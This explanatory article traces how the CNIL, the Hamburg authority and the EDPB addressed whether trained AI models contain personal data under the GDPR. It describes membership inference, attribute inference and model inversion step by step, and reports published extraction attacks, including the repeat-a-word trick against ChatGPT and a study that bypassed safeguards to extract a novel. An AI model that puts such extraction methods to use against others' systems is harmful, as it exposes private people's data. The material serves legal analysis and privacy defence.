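# Félicien Vallet and the CNIL on whether trained AI models contain personal data

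## Before 2024: how personal data can remain in a trained model

The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) is France's data protection authority. It informs people of their rights over their data, advises and inspects organisations, and sanctions those that break the rules. France created it in 1978 along with the country's first data protection statute, and since 2018 it has applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. It added a department for artificial intelligence in 2023, according to *Intelligence artificielle et protection des données*, a slide deck by the department's head, Félicien Vallet (2024).

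One question facing that department is whether an AI model trained on personal data itself contains personal data. If it does, the GDPR covers the model as well as its training data, and anyone who stores, shares or runs the model may have duties to the people whose data it contains. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took the view that the GDPR applies to many such models. The technical grounds for that view are older, and Vallet had set out many of them for the CNIL by 2022.

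Vallet is a computer scientist with an engineering degree (2007) and a doctorate (2011) from Télécom Paris, and before joining the CNIL he researched speech signals and automatic information extraction from multimedia content at France's Institut national de l'audiovisuel, according to the OECD's profile *Félicien Vallet*. He also writes for LINC, the CNIL's digital innovation laboratory, which dates from 2016 and, according to LINC (2026), explores how new technologies affect privacy and builds tools and experiments around them. His LINC author page, *Félicien Vallet*, lists pieces from 2018 on a project to anonymise New York taxi records while keeping them usable. The same legal test applies to anonymising a model, though the technical task is different.

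### The legal test

Article 4(1) of the GDPR, as adopted in 2016, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person can be identifiable without being named if someone can pick them out indirectly, for instance through a number, a location or a combination of traits. Under Recital 26, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, one must consider all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, by the controller (the body that decides why and how to process the data) or by anyone else. Relevant factors include the cost and time of identification, the technology available and how technology is developing.

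Under this wording, a developer cannot settle whether a model contains personal data by promising not to look for it, because the abilities of outsiders also count. The answer can also change over time, since an attack that is impractical one year may be easy a few years later.

Information that fails the test is anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to it. In its summary *AI and GDPR*, the CNIL accepts that some models are anonymous and so outside the regulation, while others, such as large language models, may contain personal data.

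### Generalisation and memorisation

A trained model is a large set of numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly measures the model's error on each example and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The goal is for the parameters to encode patterns common to many examples, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this. When a record is unusual, the quickest way to reduce the error on it may be to fit that record in particular.

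The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited organisations to test its model-auditing software, PANAME. An annex uses faces to explain how generalising differs from memorising. A model that generalises has learned the structure of a human face and can handle faces that were not in its training data, while a model that memorises has also kept the precise face of individual no. 4589. The risk of memorisation grows when the model is too complex for the data or is trained for too long on a small dataset.

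Searching a trained model's file for a name will usually reveal nothing. But some older methods, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines, keep raw training records among their parameters, as Vallet notes in LINC's *Sécurité des systèmes d'IA* (2022). With a neural network, the evidence that a record was used in training is indirect. The model behaves differently on records it was trained on, typically with a smaller error and higher confidence, and an attacker can measure that difference.

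### How the three attacks work

*Membership inference* is an attack that tries to determine whether a given person's record was in the training data. For example, a diagnostic model might return probabilities such as 99.8% ill and 0.2% healthy. If an attacker submits Mr X's file and gets a score abnormally close to 100%, this suggests that the exact file was in the training data. The CNIL describes this as only a first clue. A textbook case of a disease may also score very high, whether or not the model was trained on it.

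To calibrate the guess, the attacker builds stand-ins called shadow models. LINC breaks the procedure into steps:

1. The attacker assembles data resembling the target's training data, from public sources, for example, or by querying the target.
2. They train a shadow model on one part of these data and hold back the rest.
3. They run all the data through the shadow model and label each output "member" or "non-member", which they can do because they chose the split themselves.
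4. They train a second model, the attack model, to tell the two kinds of output apart.
5. They submit the record of interest to the real target and give its output to the attack model.

The result is only a probability, but it can still do harm, because membership alone may be revealing. Vallet gives the example of an AI system trained on patients' data to set the difficulty of a game for people with Alzheimer's disease. Anyone who can show that a person's record was used to train the system learns that person's diagnosis.

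*Attribute inference* starts from a partial profile. In the CNIL's example, the attacker knows someone's age, sex and postcode and wants to know their income. They query the model with an income of €20,000 and get a response with moderate confidence. They then try €80,000, get much higher confidence, and conclude that this is the person's income. The CNIL distinguishes this from ordinary statistical deduction, such as "people in this neighbourhood are often rich", because the aim is to recover a fact about an individual in the training data. The two are hard to separate in practice because a model that has only learned the neighbourhood pattern would also be more confident in the higher figure. One check is to repeat the exercise on similar people whose records were not used in training. If the guesses are just as accurate for them, they reflect a general correlation rather than anyone's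 record.

In *model inversion*, an attacker tries to reconstruct an approximation of the training data. The attacker starts with an image of random grey pixels and runs it through a face-recognition model, which gives a 0.01% probability that the image shows Mr Dupont. The attacker also obtains or estimates the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise that probability. Each round replaces the image *x* with *x* + *η*∇ₓ*p*(Dupont | *x*), where *p* is the model's probability and *η* is a small step size. After one round the probability is 0.05%. Over many rounds the noise turns into a face, often blurred but recognisable.

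According to LINC, inversion recovers an average representation of each class the model distinguishes. For a model that sorts cats from dogs, this might be an average cat, which harms no one's privacy. In face recognition, each class is one person, so the average is an image of that person's face. Because the privacy risk depends on the model, there is good reason to doubt any general answer to the legal question.

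### The experiments

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart showed in 2015 that the face attack works. They trained recognition models on a standard research set of 400 photographs of 40 people and reconstructed faces from the models' confidence scores. The most skilled crowd workers could use a reconstruction to pick the right person from a line-up with up to 95% accuracy. The models were small by today's standards. Inversion also generally requires close knowledge of the target, as LINC stresses too.

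Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced shadow models in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017). They trained models through Google's and Amazon's commercial services, then attacked them using only the models' outputs. On a data set of shopping records, their median accuracy was 94% against Google's service and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for random guessing. They also attacked a model trained on hospital discharge records from Texas, where being in the training data means that a person was a patient.

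Language models made the problem much easier to see because they can output their training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2, an OpenAI model whose parameters anyone could download. They used membership inference to rank the passages by signs of memorisation, such as a far higher probability under GPT-2 than under a smaller model. Of the 1,800 candidates they selected, a check against OpenAI's data confirmed that 604 were verbatim training text. These included 46 with the names of people outside news stories and 32 with contact details. Some of the extracted text came from a single document in the training set, so repetition does not fully explain memorisation.

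LINC cites an estimate by Wallace and colleagues (2020) that, in ordinary use, at least 0.1% of GPT-2's outputs contained long strings copied from a training document. A single user would rarely see such an output, but at that rate a service that answers millions of requests would produce thousands of them.

ChatGPT at first seemed better protected, because its developers had trained it to behave as an assistant and it seldom recited training text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues overcame this by asking it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. The model eventually stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it from its training data. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, and close to 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised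 personal information. Training ChatGPT as an assistant had hidden the memorised text but not removed it. For the test in Recital 26, the cost matters as much as the number of passages, because almost anyone could afford $200.

More recent measurements are mixed. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure holds at larger sizes, a model with 8 billion parameters could store around 3.6 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of its training text. They also found that once the data exceed this capacity, models memorise individual examples less and generalise more. Hayes and colleagues (2025) ran strong membership inference attacks on language models of up to a billion parameters and found them of limited use in realistic settings. The attacks scored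 below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

An average is a poor guide to the worst case, though. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract whole books from commercial systems available in 2025. After they bypassed its safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%. These percentages do not carry over to personal data, because a famous novel appears online in far more copies than a private person's address. They do show that large models can hold long texts nearly intact, and that models of the same generation differ greatly. The typical record in a very large training set probably leaves little that anyone can recover, but some records leave a great deal, and it is hard to know in advance which ones.

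### From security flaw to legal argument

*Algorithms that Remember* (2018), by Veale, Binns and Edwards, argued that some trained models could themselves be personal data under the GDPR. Lawyers had tended to treat models as intellectual property and to apply data protection law only to the data that went in. Veale, Binns and Edwards pointed to attacks that recover information about people from a model as evidence that training is not a one-way process. If someone with a model and some additional facts can recover information about particular people, the model resembles pseudonymised data, meaning records stripped of names that can be linked back to individuals with the help of other information. The GDPR treats such data as personal, so people might have rights of access, erasure and objection against the model itself. The three presented this argument as exploratory and also asked how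 useful such rights would be.

The objection that an attack's output is only a guess is weaker than it looks, because the GDPR gives people a right to correct inaccurate data about them, which would make no sense if only accurate information could be personal. The phrase "reasonably likely" is a more serious obstacle. In 2018 the best-known attacks had taken place in laboratories, often with generous assumptions about what the attacker knew, and a court could well have found them too unlikely in practice. The language-model extractions of 2021 and 2023 weakened that argument considerably, at least for the models they targeted.

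### What Vallet and the CNIL held by 2023

Vallet's survey of the field, "Petite taxonomie des attaques des systèmes d'IA" ("Small taxonomy of attacks on AI systems"), is part of a three-article dossier that LINC published under his name in April 2022. The online version of the article on defences is dated 21 January 2022. The taxonomy sorts attacks by their aim and by whether they occur during training or use. Manipulation fools a working system, infection corrupts it through its training, and exfiltration steals information from it. Exfiltration includes membership inference, model inversion and theft of the model itself. Vallet cites the 2018 paper by Veale and his co-authors for the privacy consequences, but he approaches the attacks as a security engineer assessing risk.

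He wrote that experts still considered such attacks relatively theoretical and complex to carry out, and that someone who wanted to steal personal data might well find an easier route than building substitute models. He nevertheless urged organisations to prepare, because AI systems were spreading into sensitive uses while open code, open models and people with the necessary skills were becoming more common. The extraction of text from ChatGPT the following year supported his advice to prepare.

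The defences he recommended follow from how the attacks work. A system that returns only a label, or a coarse "low, medium or high", gives an attacker less to measure than one that returns exact scores, and a cap on queries slows any method that needs thousands of them. His article on defences (Vallet, 2022, *AI System Security*) also discusses differential privacy, a family of techniques that add calibrated noise so that no single record can have much influence on the result. The noise reduces accuracy, and he warns that developers have to balance accuracy against privacy. The same article mentions machine unlearning, research into removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, as a way for people to exercise their GDPR right to object with respect to the model. That comes close to the position of the 2018 paper, since exercising a right against a model presupposes that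 the model still holds information about the person.

In *What regulations should govern the design of generative AI ?*, an article that LINC's listing dates to April 2023, CNIL lawyer Erevan Malroux named two new issues raised by generative models: the possibility of retrieving data from the training set, and the exercise of rights directly on the model. He wrote that the CNIL had been studying both for over a year and that its new AI department would have to work out how the GDPR could provide a framework.

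Vallet described that department's programme in *Is it possible to regulate AI?*, an interview Polytechnique Insights published on 20 September 2023. He said the CNIL had created the department because AI now cut across the sectors around which the authority organises its work, from tax inspection to health and education. He named transparency, automation and security as the main issues, and under security he mentioned hijacked access, data theft and malicious uses such as phishing. He said the GDPR is technologically neutral and gives no specific instructions for AI, so the CNIL had to adapt its general principles into guidance that professionals could use. He did not discuss whether a trained model is itself personal data.

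## 2024: from an open question to the European Data Protection Board's opinion

On 10 June 2024 the CNIL opened a public consultation on AI development, which included a questionnaire on how the GDPR applies to trained models. In the consultation notice, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), it reasoned that models can memorise some of their training data, that various manipulations can extract those data, and that models could therefore fall under the GDPR even where the risks to individuals are limited. The CNIL asked when a model can count as anonymous and what should follow when it cannot. In a statement of 2 July, also titled *Artificial intelligence* (2024), it said the answers would help it develop its position.

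The consultation closed on 1 October. In his slides from the same month, Vallet listed the status of models trained on personal data, and possible limits on distributing them, among the new questions that AI raises for data protection, but he answered neither. His department, then five people with skills ranging from law to machine learning and cognitive science, may well have had a view already. But the CNIL had not yet taken a public position, and an official had little reason to announce a view just as the responses came in.

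### What the respondents argued

The CNIL received 27 responses, 17 of them from private companies, according to its summary, *Questionnaire sur l'application du RGPD aux modèles d'IA* (2025). Sixteen of the people who wrote them had legal jobs and five had technical jobs in AI, but none had a technical role directly tied to information security. This is a reason for caution, because many of the answers depend on how hard an attack is to carry out.

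All the respondents accepted that trained models pose some risk to privacy, but they disagreed about how likely an attack was. Some argued that only specialised researchers could extract data, and that an attacker often couldn't tell a real record from an invented one without other information to check it against. Others replied that a search engine might provide that information.

The CNIL had also proposed six warning signs:

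- identifying details in the training data
- rare or outlying records
- duplicated records
- many parameters relative to the amount of data
- a function, such as generating text, that makes copying more likely
- overfitting, where a model performs better on its training data than on new data

A developer whose model showed none of these might have been able to skip a detailed analysis. Several respondents objected that, without numerical limits, almost every model trained on personal data would show at least one.

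The CNIL then asked whether a measured level of risk could serve as the threshold above which handling a model counts as processing personal data. Five respondents said no and four said yes. Opponents thought the tests were too unreliable and the right threshold depended too much on the model and its data. Supporters suggested a maximum success rate for attacks, or a guarantee based on differential privacy. Many respondents also doubted that testing could ever prove a model anonymous, since a mock attack can reveal a leak but a failed attack doesn't show that there are none.

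If tests cannot settle the matter, a great deal depends on who bears the burden of proof. One respondent wanted the GDPR to apply unless the developer could show that there was no risk. Criteo (2024), an online advertising company that published a summary of its submission, wanted a model to be presumed anonymous until someone proves otherwise, provided existing techniques reveal no significant risk. It argued that a model's parameters combine the influence of many records and contain no identifier that anyone could attribute to an individual. It concluded that merely holding a model should not count as storing personal data, even if the model has "memorised" some. Criteo allowed for exceptions, such as a high risk of re-identification at low cost.

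Criteo also complained that a company's legal position would depend on outside attackers whom it does not control. That is an objection to the GDPR itself, because Recital 26 already takes into account what other people could do. Criteo's argument about its own models was stronger. They predict responses to advertisements and generate no text, nobody outside the company has access to them, and Criteo regularly retrains them on new data in which it has replaced direct identifiers. It added that discovering that a person's record was in the training data would reveal little more than that the person had consented to data collection or seen an advertisement. These facts might well persuade a regulator that a particular model is anonymous, but they have little relevance to a public chatbot.

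The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank, responded to a parallel form on the CNIL's draft guidance. In *How-to sheets on the development of artificial intelligence systems (second series)*, it wrote that a language model breaks text into fragments, so a name such as "Antoine Martin" may not exist in the model as such. It understood the CNIL's draft to treat models that make people identifiable as the exception. It also supported filtering a model's output to respect people's rights, because retraining a whole model for each request could be disproportionate. CIPL based its account of how language models work on a recent paper by Hamburg's data protection authority, and some respondents to the questionnaire adopted that authority's conclusion outright.

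### Hamburg's argument that language models store no personal data

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (HmbBfDI) published its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, on 15 July 2024, five weeks into the French consultation. The HmbBfDI concluded that large language models store no personal data. By its reasoning, storing a model is not processing under the GDPR, and people have no rights of access, correction or erasure against the model itself. They do have those rights over the inputs and outputs of a system built on the model, such as a chatbot, and developers must still follow the GDPR when they train on personal data.

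The argument begins with how a language model handles text. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are usually shorter than words, and turns each into a number. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes eight tokens, including "M", "ia", " Mü" and "ller", which also occur in many unrelated words. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to represent how tokens relate to one another, for example that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in "Mühe", "effort"). HmbBfDI regards this as a fact about the German language, not about anyone called Mia Müller.

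The legal step relies on the requirement in Article 4(1) that information must *relate to* a person. HmbBfDI reviewed what the Court of Justice of the European Union had held to be personal data, including IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. It argued that each of these serves to point to a particular person or to something belonging to them, whereas tokens and the mathematical relations between them have no such targeted link. This is the strongest part of the argument because, if the parameters do not relate to a person, they are not personal data, however easily an attack could identify someone.

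HmbBfDI also argued that, even if its first argument failed, extraction attacks might not count as a means of identification under the Court's 2016 *Breyer* judgment. That judgment, which concerned IP addresses, excludes means that the law prohibits or that take disproportionate effort. Extraction attacks require expertise and time, and a researcher can confirm that an output is memorised only by comparing it with the training data, which developers rarely publish. HmbBfDI noted that the $200 spent on the ChatGPT attack covered only the queries, not the researchers' work or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Deliberately bypassing a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany.

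The Danish authority had taken a similar view in 2023 guidance, which the Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) cited. The guidance compared a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only aggregated results. But HmbBfDI presented its paper as a contribution to debate and advised organisations to guard against extraction.

### The argument that memorising models are personal data

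The tokens themselves are a weak basis for Hamburg's conclusion. A text file also stores "Mia Müller" as a series of numerical codes, none of which relates to anyone when taken alone. The file is personal data because it preserves their order. A language model preserves order differently, by assigning a probability to each possible next token given the ones before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

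P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

If, after the words "Mia Müller lives at", a model gives each of the 20 tokens of her real address a probability of 0.99, it will produce the full address about 82% of the time. General patterns of German could not explain this. Nothing like this will happen for most people in the training data, and Hamburg's description of the model as a store of general patterns may be accurate for them, but it fails for passages that the model has memorised.

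Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, made the legal case against Hamburg's position. They argued that the format of information doesn't affect whether it is personal data. A JPEG file is personal data if it allows someone to identify a person, even though nobody can see that person's face in the file's raw contents. They also compared training to compression, which reduces the amount of data while keeping essential details, as a ZIP file does.

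The comparison is misleading if it implies that a model contains all its training data. HmbBfDI had anticipated a similar point about encryption, and answered that no key can restore the full training set from a model. But the GDPR protects people individually, so it applies even if someone can recover data about only one of them.

As an illustration, Nolte and two colleagues used GPT-J, an open-weight language model with 6 billion parameters. It correctly completed a sentence about the last name of the president of the United States with "Trump". They chose a president to avoid exposing anyone less known. When they edited the parameters to change this answer, the model gave the new answer to the original prompt but kept the old one for a related prompt. The experiment shows that parameters can hold a fact about a named person, and that the fact can be hard to remove. It doesn't show how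 often models retain facts about private individuals, who appear in far fewer documents.

Having to compare outputs with the training data is also less of an obstacle than HmbBfDI suggested. Researchers need the comparison to prove memorisation, but someone who obtains a telephone number can just call it, as the CNIL points out in its summary of responses. Since HmbBfDI wanted the GDPR to cover a chatbot's output in any case, the dispute is mainly about who must act before a leak occurs. If the model itself is personal data, that duty extends to anyone who stores or shares it.

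Other answers appeared in the same months. The law firm VISCHER proposed in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) that the answer depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the output. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the authority in Baden-Württemberg, another German state, took the view in October that someone may be identifiable from data coded as numbers. A company could therefore get different answers from two German authorities.

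### Ireland's request and the CNIL's part

On 4 September 2024, the Irish supervisory authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for an opinion under Article 64(2) of the GDPR, which lets any supervisory authority request one on a matter of general application. It noted that the national authorities had no harmonised position. It asked whether a model trained on personal data falls outside the definition of personal data "in all cases", and if not, how a developer could show that a particular model falls outside it. It also asked about the legal basis for training and the effects of unlawful training.

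The Board had eight weeks to respond, but its chair extended the deadline because the subject was complex. The Board also held an event on AI models for interested parties, which the EDPB (2025) lists among its highlights of 2024. It adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) on 17 December.

The CNIL belongs to the Board, but the documents do not show that it or Vallet contributed any of the Opinion's wording. The Board's account of how the Opinion came about names only the Irish authority, which requested it. The CNIL summarises the Opinion in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) without claiming a role in drafting it. The French consultation ended while the Board was working on the Opinion, but the CNIL has said only that the responses informed its own guidance.

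### The test for an anonymous model

The EDPB first dealt with models designed to provide personal data about people in the training data, such as a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it, or one built to answer questions about particular people using data from its training. These models cannot be anonymous, because their purpose is to provide such data.

Most models have other purposes. The Board held that information from the training data may still be "absorbed" in their parameters, represented by mathematical objects, even if the parameters look nothing like the original records. A model is not anonymous if anyone can use means reasonably likely to be used to extract information about identifiable people in its training data.

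From this the Board concluded that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". The Board was answering Ireland's question about "all cases" and meant that some models are anonymous and others are not, though out of context the phrase could seem to mean that no such model ever is. Its next sentence calls for a case-by-case assessment. The Board also discusses what happens when a developer anonymises a model after training it unlawfully, which would be pointless if no model could qualify as anonymous.

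To count as anonymous, a model must pass two tests, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used:

1. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant.
2. The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether or not the user intends to, must also be insignificant.

Both must hold "for any data subject", meaning for every person whose data the developer used. A model trained on records about a million people would fail if it gave out one person's address in response to a simple query, even if it revealed nothing about the other 999,999. Its average leakage would be tiny, so a developer who measured only the average would overlook that person.

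The first test concerns someone with access to the model itself, so a filter that blocks personal data in a chatbot's answers is not enough. The filter can make it harder to obtain personal data through queries, but anyone with a copy of the parameters can run the model without the filter. The EDPB therefore told authorities to consider direct access, including by third parties who were never supposed to have it.

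Who can access a model still affects how much testing it needs. An unknown number of people may attack a public model with unknown methods, while ordinarily only employees can reach an internal one. Besides the factors in Recital 26, authorities may consider how unusual and precise the training records are and what additional information an attacker could obtain.

### The evidence authorities should examine

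In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, advised judging anonymisation by whether someone can single out a person in a dataset, link records about them or infer information about them. Models rarely contain separate records, but they do allow inference, so the EDPB considered them very likely to need a thorough evaluation before anyone can call them anonymous.

It gave authorities a list of things to check, without making any of them decisive:

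| Area | What an authority might examine |
|---|---|
| Data | whether the developer avoided unsuitable sources, used anonymous or pseudonymised data, and filtered out irrelevant personal data |
| Training | methods that reduce overfitting, and privacy techniques such as differential privacy |
| Outputs | measures that make it harder to obtain personal data through queries |
| Checks on the design | audits, code reviews and theoretical analysis of whether the chosen measures work |
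| Attack tests | who tested the model, when and how, and with what results against membership inference, inversion, regurgitation and other attacks |

The Board agreed with the sceptics among the CNIL's respondents that a successful test against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. A developer therefore cannot rely on a single test.

The Board placed the burden of proof on the controller. If an authority cannot confirm from the documentation and other evidence that the controller took effective measures to anonymise a model, it may find that the controller failed to demonstrate compliance, as Article 5(2) requires. Criteo had wanted models to be presumed anonymous until someone proved otherwise, but the Board did not adopt that presumption. Criteo had also feared a requirement of zero risk, but the Board accepts an insignificant likelihood that personal data can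 be obtained from a model.

The Board did not estimate how many models would pass its test for anonymity. Nolte and colleagues read the Opinion as implying that most would not. The CNIL was slightly more cautious, writing in *AI* (2025) that the GDPR "often applies" to models trained on personal data because they can memorise it. Both readings are plausible for large language models, but they depend on the technical evidence as much as on the Opinion.

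### How far the Opinion answers Hamburg

The Opinion is incompatible with Hamburg's general conclusion. The EDPB did not mention the Hamburg paper in its reasoning on anonymity, but it rejected the central step in the paper's argument. It held that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and that this is particularly true of AI models, whose parameters represent statistical relationships in the training data. Someone may be able to obtain personal data, accurate or not, from those relationships.

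The two authorities also disagreed about membership inference. HmbBfDI set it aside because it indicates only that a developer probably used a record in training, which doesn't prove that the model stores it. The Board included it among the risks, which fits the purpose of the law better because membership alone can reveal something as sensitive as a diagnosis.

But the Board did not go through the judgments Hamburg relied on. It pointed to the breadth of the words "any information" and did not discuss whether the Court requires the kind of targeted link Hamburg described. Hamburg's reading of those cases can also be challenged on its own terms, because Hamburg accepted that information can relate to someone through its content as well as its function. A memorised address relates to the person who lives there because of its content, even if nobody designed the model to store it.

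Part of Hamburg's second argument still holds. For its standard of an "insignificant" likelihood, the Board cited the same paragraph of *Breyer* that HmbBfDI had used, and it kept cost and time among the relevant factors. A developer can therefore still argue that extracting data from a particular model would take disproportionate effort. This argument fails for personal data that a model outputs by accident in ordinary use, because no attack is needed to obtain it.

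The Board's answer is least developed on illegal attacks. *Breyer* excludes means of identification that the law prohibits, and HmbBfDI had suggested that German criminal law might prohibit some extraction attacks. The Board mentioned legal safeguards as part of a model's context but did not explain how much a criminal prohibition should count, especially against attackers willing to ignore it. It addressed the Opinion to supervisory authorities, so a court could still give that prohibition more weight. When HmbBfDI published its paper, the Court of Justice had not yet ruled on whether language models store personal data.

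## 2025 and 2026: the CNIL's method for deciding whether a model is covered

The EDPB told supervisory authorities to judge models case by case, but a developer needs an answer before any authority examines its model. On 22 July 2025 the CNIL (2025) published a method for reaching one, which it calls a status analysis. The developer estimates the likelihood that someone could re-identify people in the training data, and documents the evidence. The GDPR applies to the model unless that likelihood is insignificant.

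### Who must carry out the analysis

Every model trained on personal data needs a status analysis. The CNIL expects this duty to fall on the provider in most cases, because the provider chooses the model's purpose and its training data. A provider that concludes its model is anonymous must be able to show an authority why.

According to flow charts that the CNIL (2025) published with the method, two situations need no testing. If a model was trained without any personal data, the question of whether it contains such data does not arise. If a provider designed a model to give information about people in its training data, the GDPR applies regardless of test results.

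For everything in between, the CNIL says the file should contain, besides test scores, any advice from the organisation's data protection officer, the precautions taken for each data source, and attack scenarios covering the weakest to the strongest attackers. It may also include theoretical arguments, such as that the model is too small to retain much of its training data. An estimate like the 3.6 bits per parameter reported by Morris and colleagues could support this argument, although even a small model could store a few unusual records.

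### From warning signs to attack tests

The next step is to look for signs that the model may have memorised personal data. The CNIL kept the signs from its 2024 consultation, added others such as the absence of differential privacy, and suggested remedies:

| Warning sign | Why it matters | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying data, such as names, faces or exact dates of birth | whatever the model memorises may point straight to a person | delete, generalise or pseudonymise these details |
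| Rare records | they do not fit the general pattern, so models tend to memorise them first | remove or aggregate them |
| Duplicated records | repetition gives them more weight in training | remove exact and near copies |
| Many parameters relative to the data | the model can fit individual details | use a smaller model |
| Overfitting | the model has learned its training examples too closely | train for less time |
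| No differential privacy | nothing formally limits the influence of a single record | add calibrated noise during training |

The CNIL also counts the use of personal data in fine-tuning, functions such as text generation, and published attacks on comparable models.

The CNIL still sets no numerical limits, despite objections in the consultation. It says that the number of parameters that should cause concern depends on the model's function and the volume of data. But the signs now matter less, because a provider whose model shows none of them must still complete the rest of the analysis and may have to test the model.

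One sign can be enough to require testing, even for a model that doesn't generate text. In one of the CNIL's examples, a model predicts the risk of lung cancer among people exposed to air pollution, using patients' locations, medical histories and habits. Certain areas have few patients, whose records are therefore outliers, and an attacker might use the model's scores to learn whether one of these patients has cancer. In another example, a neural network recognises household appliances from electricity consumption data, which need not include anyone's name. If only a few of the homes in the training data have a particular appliance, the network may be noticeably more confident about those homes, which would reveal that their data was used in training.

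In most cases, the provider has to test its own model by attacking it. The CNIL lists regurgitation tests for generative models, membership inference, inversion, other kinds of reconstruction and exfiltration, and measurements of how much a model of that design can memorise. The tests need to cover the means reasonably likely to be used, which depend partly on who has access to the model. Restricting access does not by itself make a model anonymous, however. Contracts that forbid misuse can add to technical protection but cannot replace it.

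The CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks and moving on to harder ones. This saves work, because a single success by realistic means is enough to bring the model under the GDPR. A provider can conclude that a model is anonymous only if all the relevant attacks fail.

This method may not fully match the Opinion. The flow charts call for a conclusion about each *type* of personal data, such as addresses or medical records, while the Board's test must hold for every person. Testing by type is practical, but a provider that only calculates an average for each type could miss the one patient whose record leaks. The warning about rare records reduces this risk if the provider then tests those records separately.

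### The hospital example

The CNIL illustrates the order of testing with the example of a hospital that wants a language model to help write consultation reports. The hospital trains the model on publicly available text, then fine-tunes it on medical reports in which it has replaced identifying details with pseudonyms. Because of the warning signs, the hospital runs attack tests on the model, starting with simple queries. These extract personal data from the public text, but so far no medical data.

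The GDPR now applies to the model whether or not the hospital continues testing. If the hospital stops, it must assume that simple attacks could extract every type of data in the training set, including the medical reports, and treat the likelihood as high. If it continues with harder attacks, it can estimate the risk to the medical reports separately. That estimate affects which safeguards it needs, because leaking a diagnosis is usually much more harmful than leaking a sentence from a public website.

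Under the rule, if the hospital stops testing before it reaches the sensitive data, it avoids further tests but must protect the model as if patients' records were easy to extract. Further testing helps only if the harder attacks fail and the hospital can show that it seriously attempted them. The hospital also cannot rely on the pseudonyms alone, because a rare illness combined with a date and a place may still identify someone.

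### Using a covered model in a system outside the GDPR

A provider whose model is not anonymous can comply with the GDPR or try to build a system around the model that keeps the personal data from coming out. If the provider's analysis of the system shows that the likelihood of extracting personal data by using it is insignificant, the CNIL allows a presumption that use of the system falls outside the GDPR, although the model inside remains covered.

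For example, a company might keep a language model on its own servers and sell access to a chatbot. The company would have duties regarding the model, but its customers could use the chatbot without processing the personal data in the model's parameters. The customers would still have to follow the GDPR for any personal data in their prompts.

Users, even malicious ones, must not be able to reach the model directly or recover it through the system by means reasonably likely to be used. The provider can also limit who has access, alter the model's outputs to remove personal data, encrypt the model and log its use. The provider must run attack tests on the system, and these should include attempts to reach the model through it. A model on its own needs attack tests in most cases, but not all. The CNIL recommends that providers give customers enough documentation to check the conclusion.

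The CNIL advises providers to recheck their analyses regularly as attacks improve. ChatGPT, for example, might have passed a test shortly before Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a way to extract its training text.

It is less clear whether this route fits the Opinion, which requires authorities to consider direct access to a model. The two do not directly contradict each other, because the CNIL applies that requirement to the model and exempts only the use of the system. The exemption also has some support in *Breyer*, where the Court looked at the means a particular website operator could use to identify its visitors. By the same reasoning, a chatbot customer with no realistic way to extract personal data may be in a different position from the company that holds the parameters.

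A customer may be responsible for processing that it cannot see. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the Court of Justice held that the operator of a Facebook fan page shared responsibility for Facebook's processing of visitors' data, even though the operator received only anonymous statistics. A company that has a provider run a model for its benefit is arguably in a similar position. The customer in the chatbot example can reasonably answer that it has no interest in the personal data in the parameters and does not influence how the provider handles them. The argument for an exemption is weaker for a company that installs the whole system on its own servers, because it stores a copy of the model, and encryption may be all that prevents direct access.

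### Why test results are hard to read

On either route, the CNIL requires the likelihood of extraction to be insignificant but does not say what success rate would be low enough. A success rate can also be misleading.

Suppose a membership inference attack catches 5% of members (people whose records were in the training data) and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members. A tester tries it on 10,000 people. What a flag means depends on how many of them are members:

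| Members among the 10,000 | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flagged people who are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (half) | 250 | 5 | about 98% |
| 100 (1%) | 5 | about 10 | about 34% |

If *m* is the share of members in the group, *t* the share of members the attack flags and *f* the share of non-members it flags, then the share of flagged people who are members is *mt* / (*mt* + (1 − *m*)*f*). The attack is the same in both rows of the table, but when members are rare, even a small *f* can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

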